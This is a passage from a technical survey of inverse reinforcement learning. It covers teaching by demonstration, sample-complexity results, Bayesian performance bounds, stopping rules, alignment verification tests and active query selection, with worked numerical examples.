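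Milli and Dragan then tested both assumptions on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. The robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with ordinary people than the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did with people who were trying to teach. Even with those teachers, the first robot was slightly less accurate than the second, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that the model of ordinary behaviour better described about 30% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations, a similar mix of people cut the first robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the second's, but this explains only part of the gap.

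These results are less reassuring than they look, because every tile in the data was worth either 0 or −2 and this was built into the robots. They could not infer that a person enjoyed a tile, however often the person walked over it. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm learned better from showing than from doing, but they also prevented it from giving any tile a positive weight. Neither study therefore tests the misreading we worried about at the start.

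A learner can infer more from demonstrations if it recognises that they were chosen to teach. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. It treats a reward as less likely if different demonstrations would have taught that reward better. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one, but the demonstrations came from the set-cover algorithm and so matched its assumption perfectly. Some evidence suggests that people also learn this way. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues found that human observers learned more when the demonstrator meant to show them something, and also when they believed the demonstrator meant to.

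A teacher also has to know what the learner is able to do, because demonstrating the best policy can leave the learner with less reward than demonstrating a worse one. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid where collecting a star earns 1 and collecting a plus sign earns 0.9. The best policy is to stay at a star, but the learner has its own rule that it can spend at most 10% of its time near green cells. Suppose, to simplify, that every star is next to a green cell, and that the learner tries to match how often the teacher collects each object. If the teacher collects only stars, the closest the learner can get is to collect stars 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, which earns 0.1 per step. If the teacher collects only plus signs, the learner can copy this exactly and earn 0.9 per step.

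Sometimes the learner lacks a feature that the teacher cares about. A learner that can't tell apples from pears, for example, will learn nothing from watching the teacher choose between them. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how bad a policy can be when it looks optimal to such a learner. They suggest that the teacher reduce this risk by adding to the features the learner can see.

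### How many demonstrations without a teacher?

The fruit example shows how much a teacher can reduce the number of choices needed. Suppose an apple is worth 2.5 pears, and the learner initially knows only that it is worth between 0 and 10. The person chooses between an apple and some quantity of pears, which needn't be a whole number. A teacher can narrow the value to a range 0.02 wide with two choices, by taking the apple over 2.49 pears and then 2.51 pears over the apple. A learner that chose the quantities itself could halve the range each time and would need nine choices. Random quantities would require about 1,000 choices on average.

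Most of the early proofs about how many samples a learner needs in general environments assume an optimal demonstrator and an environment that the learner doesn't know. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) assume that the learner knows the person's policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities, and that every best action beats its alternatives by at least a fixed margin. With n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are then enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal. In a second paper (2021), they prove that some problems with such a margin require at least on the order of n log n samples. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly n.

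Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder target, which is to estimate the whole consistent set to within ε. They study tasks with a deadline after H steps and let the learner sample any action in any state as often as it likes. Their learner is therefore not passive, since it never has to wait for the person to reach a state. To succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples on the order of

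H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Sampling everything equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and doubling the deadline takes eight times as many. The product S²A in the formula is also the number of transition probabilities in a table of the environment, which suggests that much of the cost comes from learning how the environment works and not what the person wants.

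The 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoids that burden by assuming the learner knows the environment. It applies to passive data consisting of n complete, independent demonstrations of a task with a deadline. The reward must be a weighted sum of d known features, and every combination of weights must affect behaviour. The learner fits an entropy-regularised model with a known β. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state.

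In earlier guarantees, the error between the learned policy and the person's behaviour shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a tenfold improvement took 100 times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence one new demonstration gives for telling the person's behaviour from the learner's. If the model is correct and each action has only one possible outcome, this divergence averages about d/(2n) for large n, where d is the number of features. With three features and 100 demonstrations, it is 0.015. An observer would then need about 200 new demonstrations, on average, to tell with odds of 20 to 1 whether the person or the learner had produced them.

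If the model is wrong, the learner approaches the best fit its features allow, which may be poor. Random outcomes can also make the error larger, though it still shrinks at the same rate.

The error in the estimated weights shrinks at the same rate, and when the model is correct and outcomes are certain, no method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the result counts an error in a weight less when that weight has less effect on behaviour. For example, suppose a person repeatedly chooses between the same two options, with β = 1, and the learner estimates how much better one is than the other. After 1,000 choices, the typical error is about 0.08 if the person picks the better option 80% of the time, and about 0.32 if they pick it 99% of the time. The guarantee also holds only after a minimum number of demonstrations, which is larger if some weight barely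 affects what the person does.

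## How a learner can tell whether it has enough data

A learner can't measure its regret because it doesn't know the true reward, but it can calculate what its regret would be under each reward that might have produced the demonstrations. If the regret is small under almost all of these rewards, the learner probably has enough data. Making "almost all" precise requires a probability for each reward.

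### From demonstrations to a posterior

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, supplies these probabilities. The learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before it has seen any demonstrations. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choices. Rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives the posterior. For a Boltzmann demonstrator,

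P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × Π π_r(a | s)

where D is the set of observed choices, the product runs over those choices, and π_r(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability of each choice if r is the reward.

Suppose staying on the grass earns 1 per step and going to the hall earns 9, 11 or 20. The learner considers these three values equally likely. The person has β = 1. They are placed on the grass three times, and they stay once and go to the hall twice.

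| Reward for going | Prior | Chance of staying each time | Likelihood of the three choices | Posterior | Regret of a learner that goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 73% | 0.053 | 16% | 1 |
| 11 | 33% | 48% | 0.131 | 40% | 0 |
| 20 | 33% | 27% | 0.144 | 44% | 0 |

A learner that goes has an 84% chance of no regret and a 16% chance of losing 1. It loses 1 if going earns only 9, because staying forever would then be better.

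Most tasks have too many possible rewards to list, so the learner samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from one reward, proposes a small random change, and solves the environment to find the Q-values under the new reward. If the new reward is more probable, the learner moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Over many steps, it visits each region of rewards in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Solving the environment again for every proposal takes the most computation.

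### The value at risk of a policy's loss

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses such a sample to bound the loss from any policy, however the learner arrived at it. The bound uses a measure from finance called value at risk. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least α. For the learner that goes to the hall, it is 0 at the 80% level and 1 at the 95% level.

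With 1,000 sampled rewards, the calculation at the 95% level takes three steps:

1. For each sampled reward, subtract the value of the learner's policy from the value of the best policy.
2. Sort the 1,000 losses from smallest to largest.
3. Read off the 950th.

If the 950th loss is 0.3, the policy loses at most 0.3 under at least 950 of the 1,000 rewards. But another 1,000 samples would give a slightly different figure. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk (ignoring ties), so the number that do so averages 950, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. The 950th loss is therefore too low about half the time. To be about 95% confident of not underestimating, the learner has to read further up the list, at position

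Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2

rounded up, where N is the number of samples. For 1,000 samples this is the 961st loss, and for 100 samples it is the 99th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss isn't a safe enough choice. These figures assume independent samples. Neighbouring samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so the learner needs more of them.

The two 95% figures measure different things. The margin covers sampling error and shrinks with more computing time. The value at risk reflects uncertainty about the person's reward function, which extra samples from the same posterior can't reduce.

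Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids with 81 cells and eight features. They fixed the scale of the reward by making the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The 95% bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of the grids. On average it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by 143, 64 and 48 after the same numbers of demonstrations. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the earlier bound gave no information. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound after one. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier bound holds for any true reward and doesn't need a prior.

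In a second test, Brown and Niekum ranked three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. They compared their bound with a simpler one, which assumes that the whole reward depends on the feature whose frequency differs most between the policy and the demonstrator.

| Policy | Average collisions | Simpler bound on loss | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
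| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The simpler bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator. Lane use affects this bound more than collisions do, since a car is always in a lane and collides only occasionally. The posterior reflects what the demonstrator did when another car was ahead, so it gives low probability to rewards that ignore collisions.

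### Deciding when to stop

A learner can use this bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) calls the demonstrations sufficient when the posterior probability that the regret is at most ε reaches α. After each demonstration, the learner updates the posterior, finds the best policy for the most probable reward, and computes the value at risk with its margin. It stops when the result is at most ε.

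Because the units of a reward are arbitrary, normalised regret is the regret divided by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than random. When this gap is small, a small loss can look huge. In the original grass-and-hall world, staying forever has a normalised regret of 11, because acting at random loses only 0.056.

The other rule suits a robot that already has a safe but mediocre policy. The learner stops collecting data when it is confident that its new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage. This rule only makes sense if the old policy has a positive value, because a negative value would flip the sign of the percentage.

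Trinh and colleagues compared the regret rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. The other stops when the policy reproduces every demonstration in a held-out set. In a grid task and a driving task, the regret rule was almost always right about whether the policy was good enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The rule that waits for the policy to stop changing needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, but it was wrong much more often. A policy can stop changing because recent demonstrations all carried the same information, as the commuter's recordings would. In two tasks with continuous states, the regret rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

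In another test, 11 people gave demonstrations until the robot signalled that it had enough. It was meant to do so once it was 95% confident that its normalised regret was at most 0.3.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | Rating out of 5, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating out of 5, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
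| Matches held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task. Even so, the robot stopped after over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, where the starting states were random. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people chose informative states. Cakmak and Lopes found that untrained people rarely choose the most informative ones, but their choices can still be better than random.

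Bajgar and colleagues use the same criterion for sufficiency and add a condition that the learner can check state by state. The condition is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action in the policy loses more than ε(1 − γ) compared with the best action in the same state. The total loss is then at most ε with the same probability, since discounted losses of that size add up to ε. For example, if γ = 0.9, a loss of at most 0.1 at each step keeps the total to at most 1.

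### What the certificate depends on

The main objection to all these bounds is that the 95% probability depends on the learner's assumptions. If the prior, the list of features or the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the learner can be confident in a bound that is wrong.

The prior matters most when demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards. The pairs of rewards (1, 10.62), (0, 0.62) and (−5, −49.38) for staying and going all fitted the same recordings of the entropy-regularised person. Their likelihoods are equal however long the recordings run, so their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them. If the door then begins to stick and the learner plans to keep trying to go, this plan loses nothing under the first two pairs and 39.8 under the third. The value at risk at the 95% level is 0 if the prior gave the third pair a probability of 4%, but 39.8 if it gave it 6%.

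A uniform prior over rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because it generally spreads probability unevenly over policies, as Lazzati and Metelli point out. Suppose the grass has two exits, each giving a single reward for leaving by it and nothing afterwards. If all three rewards on the grass (one for staying and one for each exit) are uniform between −1 and 1, staying forever is the best policy with a probability of 48%, and each exit with 26%. The learner therefore treats staying as the most likely policy before it has seen anyone. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make every deterministic policy equally probable, but those priors depend on the environment's dynamics, so a prior that is neutral in one building may not be neutral in another.

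A missing feature is worse than a poor prior, because the learner then gives the true reward zero probability. If the features describe lanes and cars but not pedestrians, more demonstrations can make the learner more confident in a reward that ignores pedestrians. Overestimating β also makes the bounds too low, as Brown and Niekum found when a demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the learner assumed a β of 50.

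Some checks can expose these faults:

- Recompute the bound with other priors and other values of β. If it changes a lot, the assumptions are doing work that the demonstrations should do.
- Simulate people with known rewards, including people who don't fit the model, and count how often the bound covers the true loss. This catches errors in the sampling and shows which departures from the model matter.
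- Compare the learner's predictions with new choices by the real person. Systematic errors point to a missing feature or a wrong β. New choices in the old environment can't expose a bad prior over rewards that all predict the same choices, so some of the comparisons have to come from elsewhere.

The learner can do without the prior. Villin and colleagues draw an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, wide in directions that the demonstrations reveal little about and narrow in the others. With high probability, it contains the true weights, or at least the part of them that the available environments can reveal. To bound the regret in an environment, they multiply the ellipsoid's squared size by a measure of how much behaviour in that environment depends on the poorly known directions. The learner still has to know the features, β and a limit on the size of the weights.

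The guarantee applies only once the learner has gathered enough information in every direction that can be learned, and the amount required grows with the fourth power of the task's length. The learner can't check whether it has gathered enough, because the amount it has gathered depends on the true reward. It can compute a bound in advance, but the bound is loose. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues set the initial phase to a third of the budget, and learners that skipped this phase often did better. The results are good evidence that the method learns quickly, but they don't yet give a learner a usable signal to stop.

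### Giving a finished agent a test

A person can also test the agent from outside. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short set of questions that an agent passes if and only if it has the right values. They call an agent ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the person's reward is within ε of the best achievable.

Suppose a robot must choose between one apple and some whole number of pears for someone who values an apple at 2.5 pears. A tester needs only two questions to check that the robot will choose correctly. If it chooses an apple over two pears, and three pears over an apple, it will make every such choice correctly. The tester doesn't need to find out the robot's exact exchange rate, which is why testing can take fewer questions than learning.

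The general method uses the same half-spaces as the set-cover method for teaching, but with strict inequalities. For every state, best action a and worse action b, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

where μ lists discounted feature totals, as before. If the test allowed equality, a robot with a reward of zero everywhere would pass and could then do anything. The tester drops the redundant inequalities and asks about the rest. In a small island world, where the goal is worth 50, land −1 and water −50, two questions remain. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander on land, and the other that it prefers land to water.

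The proof requires that the robot act rationally on a weighted sum of the same features the person uses. It also requires that the tester be able to ask for the robot's weights, rewards, values or preferences between recorded paths. Watching the robot's actions can't prove exact alignment, because a robot that chose correctly this time may be choosing at random and may do something else next time.

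In a driving simulator, the tests came from a simulated person's preferences between pairs of recorded drives. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 preferences. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low to approve a robot for driving.

The basic test covers one environment. Brown, Schneider and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can verify alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester has to see the robot's whole policy in both. By contrast, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ordinary behavioural tests, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, as filters that show only how a model behaves under the tested conditions.

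A learner that writes its test questions from its own learned reward will pass even when that reward is wrong. New answers from the person can expose the error.

### Choosing well when the data can't suffice

Sometimes the learner has to act although several very different rewards remain possible. Most methods pick one reward that fits and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead look for the choice whose worst loss is smallest:

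min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Here x is whatever the learner must decide, r ranges over the consistent set, and L is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The resulting worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data is for this purpose. The test by Skalse and colleagues checks only whether the remaining ambiguity could change the answer, while the worst-case loss also measures by how much.

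Lazzati and Metelli give the example of Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much better one policy is for Alice than another, and the true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards that still fit the data give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes these two extremes and returns their midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data could give an error as large as 1.64. Because the range includes 0, the data doesn't show which policy Alice prefers, and asking her another question would be better than acting on the midpoint.

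The same calculation applies to the sticking door. Suppose the learner has recordings from the working door and knows that the reward for staying is between −5 and 1. The loss from either policy is then largest at one end of that range:

| r(stay) | r(go) | Loss from trying to go | Loss from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.62 | 0 | 9.3 |
| −5 | −49.38 | 39.8 | 0 |

Staying has the smaller worst-case loss. The learner can do slightly better by choosing at random at the start, with a 19% chance of keeping trying and an 81% chance of staying, which limits the expected loss to 7.5 under either reward. But this result depends heavily on the range of rewards. With no limits on the rewards, both policies have an unlimited worst-case loss, so the method can't be used to choose between them. It also gives an extremely improbable reward as much influence as a likely one.

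Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, seek a compromise between the worst case and the average. They argue that a car should assume an unknown object on the road is dangerous, while a robot vacuum cleaner can carry on over an unfamiliar carpet pattern. Their method starts from a posterior and replaces the value at risk with the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The value at risk does not measure how bad those cases are, and finding the policy that minimises it is NP-hard. Linear programming can find the policy that minimises the conditional value at risk in polynomial time.

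Suppose the posterior gives the first pair of rewards a probability of 96% and the second 4%. Trying to go has an average loss of 1.6 and a value at risk of 0, but its conditional value at risk is 31.8. Staying has an average loss of 8.9 and a conditional value at risk of 9.3. The user sets how to weight the average against the worst cases. A learner that has to commit to one of the two policies will keep trying only if the average gets more than about 75% of the weight. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with a reinforcement learning algorithm and takes its posterior from people's preferences between demonstrations. Its method performed significantly better than other leading imitation methods when the demonstrations left the reward highly ambiguous.

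## Choosing the starting states from which to ask for a demonstration

A learner can tell from a bound on regret that it needs more demonstrations, but not which ones to ask for. The simplest thing the learner can choose is the state where a demonstration starts, while the environment stays the same. In some methods the person then gives a whole demonstration from that state, and in others only the action they would take there.

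The learner ranks the possible starting states by an acquisition function, which scores how useful each query is likely to be. Ideally, the score would be based on the regret expected to remain after the demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues explain that this takes too long to compute, because the learner would have to update its posterior, find a new policy and calculate that policy's regret for every combination of starting state, plausible reward and possible demonstration. Researchers instead use acquisition functions that are faster to compute, but each of the older ones fails in some simple case.

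Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this kind of query in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that the learner can use such queries to find out the person's policy, but not which of the rewards that fit the policy is the true one. To find the true reward, the learner has to change something else, such as the dynamics, which Villin and colleagues let it choose.

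### Asking where the policy is uncertain

Lopes and colleagues send the query to the state where the learner is least sure how often the person takes each action. Every reward in the posterior implies a probability for each action. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins, and let μ(k) be the posterior probability that the person's chance of taking action a in state s falls in bin k. The score is the entropy of μ, averaged over the A actions:

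H̄(s) = −(1/A) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k)

The entropy is 0 if all plausible rewards fall in the same bin and highest if they are spread evenly over the bins.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which choosing the state with the highest policy entropy leads the learner to the wrong state. Suppose that in the kitchen, each of two actions independently has a 90% chance of earning 3 and a 10% chance of earning 2. In the garage, one action earns 1 and the other earns either 5 or 7, which are equally likely. The learner already knows the best action in the garage, but in the kitchen it has a 9% chance of picking the worse one. With β = 2, the policy entropy is 0.860 bits in the kitchen and 1.0 bits in the garage, so the learner asks for a demonstration in the garage.

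These figures leave out the bins. In the garage, the person takes the better action 99.97% of the time if it earns 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it earns 7. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both probabilities fall in the top bin. The garage then scores 0, and the learner correctly asks about the kitchen. The garage would need about 3,000 bins to score 1.0. But the objection still holds for other rewards. If the better action in the garage earned 1.5 or 2, the probabilities would be 73% and 88%, and the garage would score 1.0 even with ten bins.

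Policy entropy also doesn't measure how much the learner will gain from a single answer. With the original rewards, an answer in the garage gives about 0.00015 bits of information, because the person does the same thing almost every time. An answer in the kitchen gives about 0.085 bits, more than 500 times as much. So the garage would be a poor choice even if the only aim were to learn the rewards.

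### Asking where the candidate rewards disagree

Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the mistake in the garage by considering only which action is best under each reward. Their learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and gives each one a probability p(r). Let hᵣ(s, a) be 1 if a is a best action in state s under reward r, and −1 if it isn't. The learner asks about the state with the lowest value of

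W(s) = maxₐ Σᵣ p(r) hᵣ(s, a)

which measures the support for the most popular action. W is 1 in the garage, where every reward agrees, and 0.82 in the kitchen. After each answer, the learner raises the probability of the rewards that make the person's action best and lowers the others.

Under certain conditions, the probability that the learner still favours the wrong policy after t questions is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ, where N is the number of candidate rewards. The constant λ depends on how often the person makes mistakes and on how evenly the candidate rewards can disagree. With two actions and a person who is wrong 10% of the time, λ is at most 0.1. If λ is 0.1, reaching 95% confidence with 500 candidate rewards takes about 92 questions, and doubling the number of candidates adds seven more.

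One condition is that a chain of states connects any two states, with only one candidate reward recommending a different action at each link. This fails if the list of candidate rewards allows every possible policy. With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies, and if all of them remain possible, the person's answer in one state gives no information about any other. The learner then has to ask about every state, and Melo and Lopes expect little benefit from choosing the queries. The bound can also become useless when several actions are equally good in a state, because no answer can single out one as the best. Melo and Lopes therefore give another version in which the learner only tries to find one of the best actions in each state.

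In tests on small random environments, the method chose slightly more accurate policies than two earlier methods, but this made little difference to how well the policies did the task. The list of 500 candidate rewards always included the true one, which a learner can't count on in practice.

The method also ignores how much reward a mistake would lose. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where one branch earns 2 and the other loses 2, and then a second fork where one branch earns 10 and the other loses 10. It doesn't know which branch is which at either fork. W is 0 at both, so the method gives the robot no reason to ask about the second fork first, even though a mistake there would lose five times as much.

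### Asking where the loss could be large

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the stakes into account. Their learner finds the best policy π for the most probable reward and asks about the state with the highest

VaR_α [V\*(s) − V^π(s)]

This is the same value at risk as before, computed separately for each starting state s. The learner stops asking when the value at risk is below a chosen limit in every state.

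Brown and colleagues use a grid with coloured cells to show how their value-at-risk method differs from policy entropy. After one answer, the policy-entropy learner asks again about a state next to a blue cell. The robot has to cross blue from anywhere on that side of the grid, so knowing how bad blue is wouldn't change what it does there. The value-at-risk learner instead asks about a state next to a yellow cell, which the robot can avoid.

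Bajgar and colleagues give the two forks as a counterexample to this method. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks its branches at random has an expected loss of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 if it starts at the first fork and 10 if it starts at the second. The learner therefore asks about the first fork. If the robot is equally likely to start at either, its average regret is 10.5. Learning the right branch at the first fork reduces this to 9.5, while learning it at the second reduces it to 1.

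Value at risk fails here because its score for the first fork includes the loss from a mistake that the robot would make later. Bajgar and colleagues suggest scoring each state only by the loss from the choice made there, which is 2 at the first fork and 10 at the second. The problem also disappears if the person gives a whole demonstration, because one that starts at the first fork also passes through the second.

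Choosing queries by value at risk reduced the loss faster than choosing them by policy entropy or at random in grids of 64 cells with 48 features. In a grid with barriers, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as value at risk to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The advantage was small in a test where almost every state was informative. Brown and colleagues simulated a robot learning where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random layouts and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than asking about random layouts.

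### The jail that one method never leaves

All three of these scores are for queries about a single action. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the only earlier method for choosing where a whole demonstration should start is one that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023. The learner averages the person's policy over the posterior, giving a policy π̂, and adds up the entropy of its predictions along the demonstration:

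score(s₀) = E [Σₜ H(π̂(· | sₜ))]

where the sum runs over the states that the demonstration visits. The idea is to start where the learner finds the person's actions hardest to predict.

Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 × 6 grid with a jail in one corner. None of the five actions lets the robot leave the jail, so they are all equally good, and a Boltzmann demonstrator picks one at random. The entropy of each choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible with five actions. A learner that chooses the starting state with the highest entropy therefore asks for a demonstration that starts in jail. That demonstration is equally likely under every reward, so the posterior stays the same, and the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from jail without learning anything.

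An action can be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the reward or because the person chooses at random. Another demonstration reduces only the uncertainty about the reward. In the earlier example, going to the hall earns 9, 11 or 20, and the person has stayed on the grass once and gone to the hall twice. The entropy of their next choice is 0.98 bits. It would still be 0.90 bits on average if the learner knew the reward, so the answer would reveal an average of 0.08 bits about the reward. In the jail, the entropy is 2.32 bits, but all of it comes from random choice, so a demonstration there would reveal nothing about the reward.

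### Scoring a query by what the answer would reveal

Reward-EIG, one of two acquisition functions that Bajgar and colleagues propose, measures exactly this difference. EIG stands for expected information gain:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E [log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)]

where τ is the demonstration that would start from s₀ and D is the data so far. The learner estimates it for each starting state in four steps:

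1. Draw a sample of rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, simulate what a Boltzmann demonstrator would do from s₀.
3. Take the log of the simulated demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it, and subtract the log of its average probability under all the sampled rewards.
4. Average the results.

A demonstration is informative if it is much more likely under one reward than under the others. The probabilities of the environment's random events cancel out in the third step, so only the person's choices affect how informative the demonstration is.

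Learning a good policy doesn't require all of this information. On the grass, 0.05 of the 0.08 bits are about whether going is a mistake, which it is only if going earns 9. The other 0.03 bits help distinguish 11 from 20, but going is best in both cases.

The second acquisition function, PAC-EIG, counts only the 0.05 bits. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which refers to the earlier criterion that the regret is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Measuring information about the policy's total regret can miss useful queries. Suppose the learner's policy takes an action worth 0, while one of two alternatives is worth 50 and the other −100, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Its regret is certain to be 50, so a query can't reveal anything about the size of the regret, even though it could show the learner how to avoid it.

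Bajgar and colleagues therefore compare the policy's action with each alternative separately. For every state s and alternative action a, they give the policy's action one of three labels:

- correct, if it is at least as good as a
- approximately correct, if it is worse than a by less than ε(1 − γ)
- not correct, if it is worse than a by ε(1 − γ) or more.

PAC-EIG is the information that a demonstration is expected to give about the whole set of labels E:

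PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

The estimate works as before, except that the first probability in the third step comes from averaging over all the sampled rewards that give the same labels.

The learner uses the policy that takes the action most likely to be best in each state, but only to choose its queries. In the example with 50 and −100, this policy would take one of the two risky actions.

A variant multiplies the loss in each state by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it, so mistakes in states the policy never visits don't count.

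### Why the learner can't get stuck

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG keeps learning until some policy meets the criterion. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose every policy still has more than a δ chance of a regret of ε or more. As before, a policy that loses that much in total must lose at least ε(1 − γ) in some single choice. With S states where this could happen, at least one must have a probability of δ/S or more.
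2. In that state, the learner's action also has at least a 1/A chance of being the best one, since the learner picked the action most likely to be best. These two possibilities predict different behaviour. If the learner's action is best, the person takes it at least as often as any alternative. If an alternative is better by ε(1 − γ), the person takes the alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. The answer must therefore give some information about which is true.
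3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the labels. Each query removes at least a fixed amount on average, so this can't go on forever.

The first theorem gives the minimum information from the best query, for any δ up to 1/2:

EIG_min = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

The second theorem divides the initial uncertainty by this minimum. There are three possible labels for each combination of a state, a chosen action and an alternative, so the initial uncertainty is at most SA(A − 1) log 3. The expected number of queries is therefore at most

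4 log 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

The proof covers queries about a single action, but a whole demonstration includes the action taken in its starting state, so it gives at least as much information.

Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. Melo and Lopes had already allowed for demonstrators' mistakes, but they guarantee that the learner picks the right policy from a list, not that its regret is small.

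### Learning the reward or learning a good policy

Bajgar and colleagues tested the acquisition functions in three kinds of grid, with 16 random seeds for each and 150 queries per run, using simulated Boltzmann demonstrators.

| Environment | Answer to each query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid with a jail, three unknown rewards, β = 4 | Whole demonstration | Both new methods found the best policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs, and action entropy always asked about the jail |
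| 10 × 10 grid, unknown reward in every cell, two possible starting states for the final policy, β = 4 | One action | PAC-EIG weighted by expected visits reached zero regret by query 50, ahead of Reward-EIG and value at risk |
| 8 × 8 grid, unknown reward in every cell, any starting state for the final policy, β = 2 | One action | Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and value at risk did about equally well, ahead of the older entropy methods and random queries |

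In the 8 × 8 grid, which had no jail to get stuck in, the learner using action entropy made little further progress after about 50 queries. It kept asking about states where several actions were almost equally good.

The last two rows show when it matters whether the goal is to learn the reward or a good policy. In the 8 × 8 grid, the final policy could start anywhere, so the learner had to know how to act everywhere, which required learning most of the reward. In the 10 × 10 grid, the final policy had to act well only along the routes from two cells, but Reward-EIG used queries to learn about cells that the policy would rarely visit.

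The weighting by expected visits seems to have made the difference. Without it, PAC-EIG did about as well in the 10 × 10 grid as Reward-EIG and value at risk. This may be partly because of how the learner estimates PAC-EIG. With 100 states and five actions, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so a few hundred sampled rewards could easily all have different sets. If they do, averaging over rewards with the same labels changes nothing, and the estimate is identical to that for Reward-EIG.

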